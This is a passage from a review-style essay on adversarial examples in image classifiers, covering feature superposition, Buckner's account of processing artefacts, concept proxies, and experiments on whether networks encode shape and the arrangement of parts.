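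Adversarial training sometimes raises the number of effective features, which it should never do if robustness requires giving up superposition. The number fell by up to 60% in tasks with ten classes but rose in tasks with two, sometimes doubling. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their effective features, while the late layers ended up with up to four times as many as before. The increase disappeared when Bereska and colleagues cut the network to a quarter of its width. They conclude that a network with spare capacity can become robust by adding features, while one short of capacity has to prune them.

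This contradicts the simple prediction but does not rule out interference as a cause. A network could represent more features while the harmful overlaps between them shrink, and the effective number does not measure overlaps.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated Gorton and Lewis's toy experiment at four levels of feature rarity and found the same drop in superposition. To test which features adversarial training removes, Elimadi built data with 30 strong features, scaled by 6, to represent robust features, and 70 weak ones, scaled by 0.2, to represent non-robust features. Adversarially trained networks dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every level of rarity, while ordinary networks kept all 100 features at the two highest levels.

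The result suggests a link between the two accounts, in which a network under attack stops representing its fragile features and so has fewer to fit into the same space. But the set-up almost guaranteed this result. The loss was the squared error of the rebuilt list, so a weak feature counted about 1/900 as much as a strong one. The attack's budget was also at least five times the size of a typical weak feature, enough to overwhelm it. Unlike non-robust features, none of the features predicted a label. Elimadi acknowledges that the strong and weak features only approximate the original categories.

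### Attacks that follow the overlaps

If crosstalk between features causes an error, the overlaps between their directions should determine which perturbation produces it. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They define superposition as representing more features than there are dimensions, with at least two feature directions not at right angles, such that some decoder can still recover every feature approximately. Many classifiers have too few dimensions to give each class a direction at right angles to all the others. For example, ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet scores from 512 numbers.

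Their main test used an artificial task. Each input contains a block of numbers for every class, and the right label is the class whose block has the largest total. A network without any max(0, ·) steps squeezes the input through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes. Because the label follows from a sum, the researchers could recompute it after each perturbation and count only the attacks that left the right answer unchanged. For this network, the best perturbation under an L2 budget is proportional to

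Eᵀ(w_b − w_a),

where E is the table of weights leading into the narrow layer, Eᵀ is the same table with rows and columns exchanged, and w_a and w_b are the directions of the original and the new class. An attack from class a to class b therefore also changes the inputs for any third class whose direction overlaps with the difference between the two.

Perturbations found by projected gradient descent matched this formula closely, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions give 0. This is weak evidence for superposition because the formula is just the gradient of the gap between two scores. It holds for any linear network, whether or not its features share neurons, and an effective gradient attack should find the direction it gives.

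In the control experiments, when the layer had one dimension per class, the network learned class directions at right angles to each other, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When the layer had two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% with two classes to 75.8% with four, 31.0% with six and 11.1% with eight. When the researchers forced one class to stay at right angles to the others, attacks between the other classes did not affect that class's inputs.

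The same set-up could explain why attacks transfer between networks. Features that often occur together would often interfere, so training tends to arrange them to avoid this. Correlations in the data therefore limit the arrangements a network can learn. With uncorrelated inputs, networks trained from different random starting weights learned different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Correlating the inputs in pairs raised this to 33%, and correlating them all in a ring, so that neighbouring classes tended to occur together, raised it to 98%. Rotating an entire arrangement doesn't affect transfer, because the overlaps and the best perturbation stay the same.

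Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers, a common type of image classifier, with a narrow layer before the final scores. For each successful attack, they compared how much the perturbation changed the score of each uninvolved class with the change predicted from the overlaps. One attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". The table gives the results for attacks on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 2/255.

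| Dimensions for ten classes | Correlation between predicted and actual pushes | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 50.2% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 66.5% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 74.8% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 77.2% |

The effect can also occur without a narrow layer. In networks without one, a stronger penalty on large weights cut the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

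Accuracy under attack stayed flat, which Stevinson and colleagues take as a sign that the weakness does not come from a general lack of capacity. Such a lack would have lowered accuracy under attack as well as accuracy on corrupted images. But the same results also fit poorly with their own explanation. Giving ten classes ten dimensions removed most of the overlap between them and hardly helped against attacks. Of the images that a network labelled correctly, about 20% survived the attack with two dimensions and 15% with ten. Overlap in the last layer thus influences which other scores an attack disturbs, but the attack succeeds without it. Features in earlier layers may still interfere, which the main experiments did not measure. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

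### Added evidence or crosstalk

A small perturbation can make a network label a picture of a panda "gibbon". If useful but fragile features are responsible, the perturbation has added evidence of a gibbon, which the network has detected. If crosstalk is responsible, the perturbation has slightly changed many other features whose directions overlap with those for gibbons. The picture then contains no more evidence of a gibbon than before, and both the network's internal representation and its label are wrong.

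Each of these can happen without the other. The classifier with ten thousand faint numbers receives each number separately, so it has no crosstalk, but a small perturbation still reverses its answer. In the example with five arrows, the features are independent, so changing four of them adds no evidence about the fifth, but the fifth's readout still changes.

In a trained image classifier, interference is harder to separate from real similarity between classes, because the overlaps between features partly follow the data. In Stevinson and colleagues' networks trained only on CIFAR-10, the direction for "cat" was closer to "dog" than to most other classes. A perturbation that raises the dog score by adding faint cat features exploits this overlap, but it also adds something that dogs and cats share. When a network was first trained on 14 million other images, its accuracy was near 100%, its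 class directions were almost evenly spaced, and their order varied between training runs. Overlaps between classes are therefore unlikely to explain why adversarial examples transfer between such networks.

Gorton and Lewis also try to explain the shifted-label experiment, in which a second network trained on altered images of deer labelled "dog" learned to recognise real dogs. They suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. But if those features had nothing to do with dogs, learning them should not have helped with photographs of dogs, unless the second network's features happened to overlap in the same way. The experiment is easier to explain if the perturbations added evidence of dogs. Interference is a more plausible explanation for Nakkiran's perturbations, which did not transfer between networks and taught a new network nothing useful.

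To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could train two networks on the same photographs and give one enough room to keep all its features at right angles, without changing which features it uses. If crosstalk causes the errors, the network with more room should resist attacks. If fragile but predictive features cause them, it should be about as easy to fool as the other, since the patterns would still predict the labels. Extra room removed the adversarial examples in the artificial task but not in the vision transformers, though only the class directions had gained room there. Nobody has a method for giving every layer of a real network enough room. Shi and colleagues conclude that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but that the mechanism's importance in deep networks generally remains unresolved.

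### Impure features in networks with room to spare

Features can interfere with one another even when there are enough dimensions for all of them. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) analysed inputs that each combine a few patterns from a large set. The patterns are all at right angles to one another, there are no more of them than dimensions, and the network has more neurons than patterns, so each pattern could have its own neuron.

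After ordinary training, many neurons respond strongly to one pattern and very weakly to all the others. The weak responses arise because each step of gradient descent moves the weights towards whatever correlates with the label on average, which includes a little of every pattern. Allen-Zhu and Li call the weak part a dense mixture.

Suppose there are 10,000 patterns, of which 25 are present in each input at a strength of 1 or −1, and a neuron has a weight of 1 on its own pattern and 0.01 on each of the others. On an ordinary input, the other patterns contribute about 0.01 × √25 = 0.05. If an attacker adds 0.01 of every pattern, each with the most harmful sign, the other patterns contribute 0.01 × 0.01 × 9,999, or about 1, which is as much as the neuron's own pattern contributes at full strength. The perturbation's L2 norm is a fifth of the input's.

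Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a two-layer network trained this way is almost perfectly accurate on ordinary inputs but fails on nearly all attacked ones, even with unlimited training data. The harmful perturbation depends on the patterns and the labels but not on the network's random starting weights, so it also fools networks that started from different weights. It doesn't fit either of the two explanations neatly, because the attacker adds traces of real patterns that are relevant to the label, but these traces are far weaker than any in the data, and a robust network would treat them as noise.

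Adversarial training removes the dense mixtures and leaves most of each neuron's weights in place. Allen-Zhu and Li saw signs of the same process in larger networks. Adversarial training raised a ResNet-34's robust accuracy from 0% to 42%, while its ordinary accuracy went from above 80% to above 65%. The weights of most neurons still pointed in similar directions as before. If this is typical, ordinary training already produces most of what a robust network uses.

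Neurons can also mix features when one label covers several kinds of input. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, studied data that form k separate clusters in d dimensions, with several clusters in each of two classes. A network could devote a neuron to each cluster, and fooling it would then take a perturbation of order √d. They proved that gradient descent instead trains each neuron to respond to roughly the average of all the clusters in its class. An attacker can then weaken the response to any one cluster by subtracting a little of every cluster at once, which takes a perturbation of order only √(d/k), or a tenth of the size when there are 100 clusters.

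In this case, training the network to identify the cluster, not just the class, made it learn the clusters separately and reach the best possible robustness without adversarial training. More detailed labels also improved robustness in experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In these two theories the network already has all the dimensions it needs, so adding more would not by itself make its features pure.

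## Patterns, noise and processing artefacts

Crosstalk and dense mixtures depend on both the data and how a network processes it. They are too regular to be random noise, since the same perturbation can fool networks with different starting weights, but they are not properties of the objects in the images either. The philosopher Cameron Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, argued that the debate over adversarial examples had left out patterns of this general kind, which he calls artefacts. An artefact is a systematic, repeatable pattern that arises when an instrument or processing method interacts with the world. Critics had thought that networks were responding to random noise, while defenders had thought that the networks had found real patterns in the data.

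The shifted-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues can't rule out that networks rely on processing artefacts. It shows that networks use something that predicts the labels of new photographs, and an artefact can also predict those labels.

### A horn, a jump and a checkerboard

When a train passes, the pitch of its horn drops for anyone standing on the platform. Suppose the horn sounds at 400 hertz, the train moves at 30 metres per second and sound travels at 340. A listener hears 400 × 340/(340 − 30) = 439 hertz as the train approaches and 400 × 340/(340 + 30) = 368 hertz as it leaves. This is the Doppler effect, and a listener who didn't know about it might conclude that the horn itself had changed. The formula can be used to calculate the train's speed from the two pitches, and weather forecasters use the same effect to estimate how fast something is approaching.

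Buckner's second example is the Gibbs phenomenon, which comes from mathematics. A Fourier series rebuilds a signal by adding up smooth waves. Take a signal that stays at −1, jumps to 1, stays there for a while and drops back, over and over. Its series is

(4/π)(sin x + sin 3x/3 + sin 5x/5 + …).

With five waves, the sum overshoots to 1.18 just after the jump and then ripples around 1. With 125 waves, it still reaches 1.18, but the peak is 25 times closer to the jump. Adding more waves narrows the overshoot but never removes it. The overshoot accurately marks where the signal jumps but misstates the signal's height there.

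Neural networks produce artefacts of their own. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explained a faint chequered pattern in generated images. Many image generators start from a small image and enlarge it by using each of its pixels to add values to a square of pixels in a larger image. If the squares are three pixels wide and their centres are two pixels apart, they overlap unevenly, and some pixels receive four times as many contributions as others. The pattern appeared even in untrained generators with random weights. It disappeared when the researchers first enlarged the image by ordinary resizing and then applied the network's weights.

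Checkerboard artefacts also carry information. They show that an image was generated, and Buckner adds in a longer draft, *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), that they can indicate where the edges of objects usually lie.

Computing the gradient for a standard image classifier involves the same painting operation, so the gradient can be many times larger at some pixels than at their neighbours, for reasons unrelated to the picture. Odena and colleagues suggested that small changes to those pixels might have outsized effects and so make adversarial examples worse, but they did not test this.

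### Green and grue

Predicting well on past cases does not show that a pattern will hold in new ones. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem with an invented word, "grue". With 2050 as the cutoff, something is grue if it is green before the start of that year or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same evidence supports two predictions, that emeralds will be green in 2050 and that they will be blue.

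Whether a colour word needs a date in its definition depends on which words we start with. If we start with "green" and "blue", we can define "grue" as green before 2050 or blue afterwards, and "bleen" as blue before 2050 or green afterwards. If we start with "grue" and "bleen", we have to define "green" as grue before 2050 and bleen afterwards, so the date is not a reason to reject "grue". Goodman concluded that people prefer "green" only because it is entrenched in how they classify things and justify their claims.

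W. V. Quine attributed the preference to evolution, which shaped people to notice some similarities and not others because tracking those similarities helped their ancestors survive. This explains why green seems natural, but it does less to justify the preference. All those ancestors lived before 2050, so sorting things by grue would have served them just as well.

Training leaves a classifier with the same ambiguity. A classifier with a tilted boundary and one without can give the same label to every ordinary image, just as green and grue apply to the same emeralds before 2050. But an attacker can produce an image at any time that the two classifiers label differently. Buckner similarly compares grue to Goh's containments, which mix a reliable feature with a useless one. Buckner counts containments as unwanted artefacts because a more reliable feature could always replace one and predict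 at least as well.

Non-robust features that help classify new photographs are harder to dismiss. People do not notice them, so they are not natural in Quine's sense. But Quine's argument only gives a reason to trust the features that people find natural, and that is no reason to distrust the others. He also expected mature sciences to gradually give up the inborn sense of similarity and keep whichever features best supported successful theories. Buckner suggests that deep networks could give science a starting point that human evolution has not constrained.

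The resulting explanations might never give anyone a feeling of understanding. Buckner replies that intelligibility is only one virtue of an explanation, and that scientists could accept less of it to gain precision, accuracy or a better fit with other theories.

### Colours that most people cannot see

A network might also detect real patterns that people cannot. Most people have three kinds of colour-detecting cell in the eye, but many animals and some people have four. Plumage that looks dull to most people can be striking to a bird with four. The contrast is a real feature of the feathers even though most people cannot see it, and biologists may need to know about it to explain a mating display.

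Buckner's scientific example is protein folding. On its first entry in an international prediction contest, the program AlphaFold beat the best analytical models on 40 of 43 test proteins. Buckner speculates that such networks may rely on "interaction fingerprints", patterns spread along a whole amino acid chain that are too complex for people to grasp. The case for building biological theories on these fingerprints would then depend on whether they are artefacts and, if so, whether anyone understands their origin.

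The comparison with colour vision omits an important difference. Biologists can measure the light that feathers reflect with an instrument that works quite differently from a bird's eye, whereas the main evidence for non-robust features in photographs is that networks respond to them. Successful prediction does not establish whether a feature is a real pattern or a processing artefact. Laboratory measurements can confirm AlphaFold's predictions, but the overshoot of a Fourier series, which is an artefact, can also be used to predict correctly where a signal jumps.

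### Whether the purpose decides

Buckner grants that "artefact" is hard to define. If an artefact is an unwanted product of processing, the same pattern can be an artefact for one user but not for another. Someone using a Fourier series to find the rhythm of a heartbeat might welcome the overshoot, because it marks the sharp changes between phases of the beat, but someone measuring the heart's voltage to set a pacemaker could make a serious mistake by trusting the overshoot's height. In the longer draft, Buckner adds the example of the lens flares in J. J. Abrams's first *Star Trek* film. Flares are usually considered flaws because their shape comes largely from the lens, but Abrams wanted them.

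On this definition, whether a feature counts as an artefact depends more on the user than on the network. Defining an artefact as anything that arises from an instrument's interaction with the world is too broad, because it covers almost everything, even the green of an emerald, which depends on the eye as well as on the stone.

We can ask where a pattern comes from without asking what people want. Changing a camera's lens changes the flare but not the lamp, so the flare's shape is a poor guide to the lamp's shape. The sound of the train horn really does have a frequency of 439 hertz when it reaches the platform, as a microphone would confirm, and it is misleading only as evidence about the horn. An artefact must therefore be defined relative to a claim about a particular thing, and the same pattern can be good evidence for a different claim.

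On this reading, Buckner's three-way division applies to each use of a pattern rather than to the pattern itself. Suppose most of the gibbon photographs in a collection came from one kind of camera, which left a faint trace in every picture. A network that answered "gibbon" when it detected the trace would be responding to a real regularity in the photographs, and it would do well on new pictures from the same source. The trace would still be an artefact if anyone took it as evidence about gibbons.

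Buckner's proposed classification first separates predictive features from unpredictive ones, then features that people can recognise from those they cannot, and finally divides the unrecognisable ones into artefacts and inherent patterns. A further difficulty is that Buckner treats "robust" and "recognisable" as the same thing, but a feature that responds to something as easy to recognise as a cat's whiskers may still be fragile.

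### When networks agree

Buckner recommends triangulation for telling artefacts from real patterns. Sociologists use this method because no single survey method is fully trustworthy. They ask the same question in several very different ways and trust an answer more if it keeps recurring. Researchers could likewise train many kinds of network on the same data and see which features recur. But Buckner notes that researchers won't know what to vary until they know which design choices produce which features.

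Agreement between networks is strong evidence only if they can go wrong independently. Suppose an artefact appears in one network in five. If five networks produce it independently, all five will show it in only one case in 3,125. If it comes from a step they share, such as the program that shrinks the photographs, all five will show it whenever one does, so their agreement adds no evidence.

Different networks can share artefacts of their own processing. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, most attacks transferred between networks trained on strongly correlated data, even though the errors came from compressing the classes into too few dimensions. Transfer between standard image classifiers is therefore weak evidence that they have found a real pattern, especially when they share training photographs and methods.

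Li and colleagues came closer to a proper triangulation by varying the training method. They found that non-robust features from supervised networks were of little use to the other methods, which suggests that such features are artefacts of supervised training. The supposedly robust features stayed useful when the training method changed, but they did not make the new networks robust. On images rebuilt to contain only robust features, supervised training gave 3.5% accuracy under AutoAttack with a budget of 4/255, and contrastive learning gave 0.2%. The robustness seems to have depended more on how the original network was trained than on anything in the images.

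Disagreement between training methods does not settle whether a pattern is real either. Any number of people with ordinary colour vision would agree that the bird's plumage is dull, and all would be missing something. Similarly, some of the training methods that Li and colleagues compared may have missed a faint but real pattern.

In the longer draft, Buckner proposed another test, which the published article leaves out. The test is to change a feature and see whether what it predicts also changes. While living in Germany, Buckner used to cycle through a forest where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably triggered a migraine aura, a jagged arc that spreads across the field of vision. The aura occurred nowhere else in those years, so it perfectly predicted being in that forest, but medicine that stopped the aura would not have changed the forest. By contrast, if changing a protein's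 interaction fingerprint changed how the protein folded, that would be strong evidence that the fingerprint was more than an artefact.

This test is harder to apply to photographs, because neither painting over a panda's ears in a picture nor erasing a faint pattern changes the real panda. Researchers would have to change the animal, the lighting or the camera, and see which changes alter the feature.

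Knowing the mechanism behind a pattern would settle more than agreement can. Odena and colleagues identified the step that caused checkerboard patterns, found the same patterns in untrained networks and removed them by replacing that step. For classifiers, we have only parts of such an explanation, like the link Tanay and Griffin drew between tilted boundaries and a weak penalty on large weights. Nobody has yet traced the non-robust features of large image classifiers to their causes in this way.

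### Stand-ins for concepts

Even a network that tracks a real pattern may not have the concept that a person would use for it. Florian Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, proposes a more cautious way to describe such networks. Boge starts from a modest account in which a concept is a fairly stable but revisable representation that its owner can combine with others. Animals can have concepts in this sense. A dog that treats another dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat seems to combine its representation of that dog with two others.

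A functional concept proxy is a state that plays the same causal roles as a concept in every task within some set, but not in at least one task outside it. In one of Boge's examples, researchers found units in an image generator that were active where it drew trees. As they switched off more of these units, the generator drew fewer trees. The units therefore played the causal role of a concept of trees in the task of drawing.

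The same study found units that produced flaws such as greyish-violet smudges, and switching those units off improved the images. Boge infers that the generator had learned correlations between patterns of pixels, since it treated meaningless smudges as part of a bedroom just as much as a bed. Buckner's migraine example suggests that this inference is too quick, because a cyclist whose visual system adds a jagged arc to every ride through a forest still has the concept of a forest. The difference may be that the cyclist can recognise that the arc isn't part of the forest, while nothing suggests that the generator could do the same with its smudges.

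Boge takes adversarial examples as more direct evidence that networks have only proxies for concepts. Boge rejects as contrived the objection that they have real concepts that are alien to people. If a police officer failed to recognise a fugitive who had put on a little make-up, nobody would credit the officer with an alien concept of faces.

This comparison assumes that a change that looks small to people is also small for the network. Reversing ten thousand faint features is a very large change for a classifier that averages them, much as repainting a feather might be a large change for a bird but not for a person. Boge has better evidence from tests with simulated snow, where heavier snowfall hid more of the object but did not generally cause more errors. Even a network with an alien concept of an object should make more errors when less of the object is visible.

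Whether something counts as a proxy or a concept also depends on which tasks are considered. People's concepts fail in some situations too. Buckner (2021) warns against judging machines by an exaggerated picture of human thought, and against using words such as "genuine" to settle by definition what experiments should decide.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, is more willing to speak of concepts, and concludes that networks probably learn some that people use and some that they do not. Freiesleben speculates that there may even be many more useful concepts that people do not use than ones they do. On this view, adversarial examples still reveal a fault, because a network should give more weight to a panda's shape than to a gibbon-like texture. Raez (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, considers people's ability to identify a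 network's concepts severely limited, which makes either position hard to check.

### Clever and actually smart

Early in the twentieth century, a horse called Hans seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. He was in fact reading people's faces, and could not answer without seeing them. Researchers now call it Clever Hans behaviour when a network succeeds by using an unintended cue. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), they have found it in tasks ranging from classification to anomaly detection.

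Boge worries about the reverse case, the "Actually Smart Hans Problem". A network might succeed by tracking a feature that holds across the data but for which humans have no concept. Scientists could then predict a phenomenon without understanding it. Buckner presents such features mainly as an opportunity for science, whereas Boge sees a problem, one that is worse because a network with only proxies could not explain its findings to anyone.

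An experiment that Boge describes shows how hard it could be to recover the missing concept. A network called SciNet learned to predict the motion of a pendulum after compressing the data into three units. One unit came to track the damping of the swing, another tracked the spring constant in the pendulum's equation, and the third hardly responded. The researchers could interpret the units because physicists already knew both constants and could plot the units' activity against them. If a unit tracked a feature that nobody had yet described, they would not know what to plot its activity against.

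## Whether networks encode shape, parts and relations

Researchers know some of the features a network might use to identify objects in pictures. It could label a panda by the texture of its fur, by short stretches of outline such as the curve of an ear, or by the arrangement of its ears, eyes and muzzle. These cues nearly always agree in ordinary photographs, so high accuracy does not show which ones a network uses.

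Researchers therefore alter pictures so that texture, local outline and arrangement conflict, or so that one of them disappears. Texture here means a surface pattern that looks much the same throughout, like fur or brickwork. Local outline is the path of a short stretch of edge, and arrangement is how an object's parts are positioned relative to one another.

| Altered picture | Texture | Local outline | Arrangement of parts |
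| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shape of one object with the texture of another | changed | kept | kept |
| Silhouette | removed | kept | kept |
| Silhouette with its parts moved around | removed | mostly kept | changed |
| Silhouette with a jagged edge | removed | changed | kept |
| Same square pieces reordered to form a different object | kept | kept inside each piece | changed |

If a network gives an image the same label after one property changes, the label did not depend much on that property. A changed label is harder to interpret, because the change may have made the image unusual in other ways too.

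### A cat with an elephant's skin

Many researchers used to think that a network combines edges into parts, and parts into whole shapes, as an image passes through its layers. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* (Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck, 2016) supported this view. It found that networks trained on ordinary photographs could predict human judgements of shape and responded to very small differences in shape.

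Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested networks and people on images whose shape and texture conflicted. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. All four networks had correctly labelled the original pictures before they were combined. Human participants saw each image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture.

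Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. The figure was 22.1% for ResNet-50, 17.2% for VGG-16, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet. Many of the combined pictures were hard for both people and networks to recognise, so a substantial share of answers matched neither and is left out of these percentages.

The networks' bias toward texture came largely from their training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images classified images by shape rather than texture 81% of the time. It was also more accurate than the standard network under almost every distortion they tried, except blur, although it had not been trained on any of them.

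A cat with an elephant's skin still has pointed ears and the overall build of a cat, so a network could answer "cat" by using the arrangement of the parts or only pieces of the outline.

### Labels from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, showed how well a network can classify images with no information about how their parts are arranged. Their BagNets resemble ResNet-50, but no unit responds to more than a small square of the image, 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide depending on the version. The network computes the evidence for each class from every square separately, averages it over the whole image and applies softmax. Because an average does not depend on order, a square's position in the image does not affect the output.

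BagNets classify an image by adding up evidence from small squares of it, ignoring how the squares are arranged. With 17-pixel squares, the correct label was among the network's top five predictions for 80.5% of ImageNet photographs, about the same as for AlexNet. With 33-pixel squares, each covering about 2% of the picture, the figure was 87.6%. Because arrangement is ignored, a picture of five separate wheels gives such a network stronger evidence of a bicycle than a picture of a bicycle does. BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people in the photographs were holding the fish up.

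BagNets show that a network can do well on ImageNet without encoding arrangement, but ordinary networks might still encode it. Brendel and Bethge scrambled photographs in a way that roughly preserved local patterns but destroyed the overall shape. People found the results much harder to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. When they hid several squares of an image that were more than about 30 pixels apart, VGG-16's scores changed by about the sum of the changes from hiding each square alone, as in a BagNet. Deeper networks departed further from this sum, so they seem to combine evidence over longer distances.

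The repainted images are much harder to classify from small patches. Geirhos and colleagues trained and tested a BagNet that uses patches 9 pixels wide, and its top-five accuracy was 10.0% on repainted images and 70.0% on ordinary photographs. ResNet-50 scored 79.0% on the repainted images and 92.9% on the photographs. A network that does well on repainted images must use larger features, although these could be long pieces of outline rather than whole objects.

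### Rearranged and jagged silhouettes

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) tested the effects of local outline and overall arrangement separately. They took six black silhouettes that VGG-19 could recognise, including a camel, a hammer and a violin. In one version they moved the parts around, and in another they kept the overall shape but gave it a saw-toothed edge.

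VGG-19 still ranked the correct label in its top five for five of the six rearranged silhouettes, but for none of the jagged ones. People who saw the pictures for one second named 23% of the rearranged objects and 92% of the jagged ones. Baker and colleagues concluded that such networks use local outlines but have no access to global shape.

Six pictures and one network are weak evidence for such a strong conclusion. Rearranging the parts cut the probability of the right label by more than half on average, so the arrangement may have mattered. The saw-toothed edge also added a misleading pattern. The network often labeled the jagged silhouettes as breeds such as "poodle" and "Scotch terrier", probably because the edges resembled curly fur.

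In a further test in 2022, Nicholas Baker and James Elder cut silhouettes in two across the middle, flipped the lower half and rejoined the halves, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025). Changes meant to make the networks more brain-like did not make them sensitive to how the parts fitted together, according to AZoLifeSciences' *DCNNs are insensitive to object configuration* (2022). None of the networks accurately predicted people's judgements from one trial to the next. Doshi and colleagues point out that the method does not work for symmetrical objects.

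### The dispute over models of human vision

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argued in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision* that deep networks are not good models of how people recognise objects, although many vision scientists were by then calling them the best available.

They also question benchmarks such as Brain-Score, which rank networks by how well they predict brain activity and behaviour, averaged over large sets of pictures. A network can predict these well without working the way a brain does, just as a digital clock can predict the reading of a mechanical one without sharing any of its workings. Brain-Score includes data from an experiment that compared photographs with line drawings, but averaging hides the difference between the two. Bowers and colleagues want researchers to change one property at a time and see whether networks and people respond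 alike.

Experiments of this kind have found many differences between networks and people, and Bowers and colleagues put adversarial examples first on their list. The most direct evidence about relations comes from figures made of a few connected lines. People learned some of these figures and then saw altered versions. When one line moved from above its neighbour to below it, few pixels changed, but people rarely mistook the new figure for the original. They often made that mistake when two lines moved and the relations between the lines stayed the same, even though more pixels changed. Networks mistook both kinds of altered figure for the original, even after explicit training on such relations.

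Another experiment used new figures that could be classified by shape or by another feature, such as the colour of one segment. People relied on shape, but a ResNet-50 that had already learned to prefer shape relied on the other feature, even when the researchers froze 49 of its 50 layers and trained only the last. Bowers and colleagues take this as evidence that different training histories do not explain the difference between networks and people. The result also shows that a network's preference is a poor guide to what it encodes. The last layer could use only what the frozen layers already computed, so the network had still encoded the other feature when it preferred shape.

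Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, accept that networks differ from people in their vulnerability to adversarial examples and reliance on local features. But they see no evidence that these differences are permanent, since networks have already overcome several limitations. They are not surprised that networks trained to label still photographs fail psychological tests of other abilities, and note that for many of these tests no other model that works on actual images succeeds either.

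Schrimpf and others, from the group behind Brain-Score, reply that Bowers and colleagues offer no alternative and avoid public benchmarks. Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, regard networks as a way of expressing many hypotheses about vision. On that view, one network's failure is evidence against its particular design and training, not against networks in general. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, agree that networks will be important for modelling vision, but dispute how to measure the networks' similarity to people.

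The objection to benchmarks seems right for any network, because an average score over many kinds of picture can't show which property the network used. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) makes the more general point that data support a claim only if the method could have revealed the claim to be false. Whether networks ignore arrangement is a separate question, and the answer is different for newer networks.

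### The same pieces, two animals

Some networks now prefer shape about as much as people do, so deep networks do not have to prefer texture. As evidence, Wichmann and colleagues cite work by Dehghani and colleagues (2023) on vision transformers with up to 22 billion parameters. But Doshi and colleagues point out that a network's shape preference can also rise because it has become worse at recognising texture, so they devised a test in which texture does not help.

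They used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A network must choose among nine classes and scores a point only if it labels both pictures correctly. A classifier that ignores the order of the pieces gives both pictures the same label, so it can get one picture in every pair right, for 50% accuracy, and still score zero. Random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%.

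| Network | Training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Pairs with both pictures right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | labelled photographs | 61.3% | 5.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | labelled photographs | 76.4% | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 | images without labels | 84.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | images matched with text | 75.0% | 77.8% |

ResNet-50 scored 16.7%, and the best of the 86 networks came close to the human score. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP have similar designs and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but SigLIP got more than three times as many pairs right. Doshi and colleagues attribute this gap to the way networks like SigLIP learn, although the training data differ too. The scores are multiples of 1/72, so the test probably had 72 pairs, and differences of a few points mean little.

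To find out how DINOv2 does it, the researchers restricted its attention, the step in which a transformer updates its description of each small patch using information from other patches. The score dropped sharply when patches in a middle layer could draw only on neighbours up to two patches away, but hardly changed when they could draw only on more distant ones. This shows that the network relies on comparisons across the picture.

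They also compared internal states layer by layer. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, another high scorer, a wolf and an elephant made from the same pieces produced more similar states than two wolves made from different pieces. In the late layers, the two wolves were more similar, and sharing pieces no longer mattered. In ResNet-50, pictures with shared pieces remained more similar through the last layer.

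These results are good evidence that some networks encode how the parts of a picture fit together, but the form this information takes is less clear. New edges appear where two pieces meet, and a network might recognise the animal from those edges. Doshi and colleagues reply that BagNets, which can detect such edges, score close to chance. But the largest BagNet square is only about half as wide as one of the pieces, so the comparison doesn't rule out that other networks use features spanning two or three pieces. The test also concerns whole objects, so a network could pass it without separate internal states for "ear" and "above". Such a network might not be able to apply the same relation to new parts, as people did with the line figures.

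### Errors on easy questions about pictures

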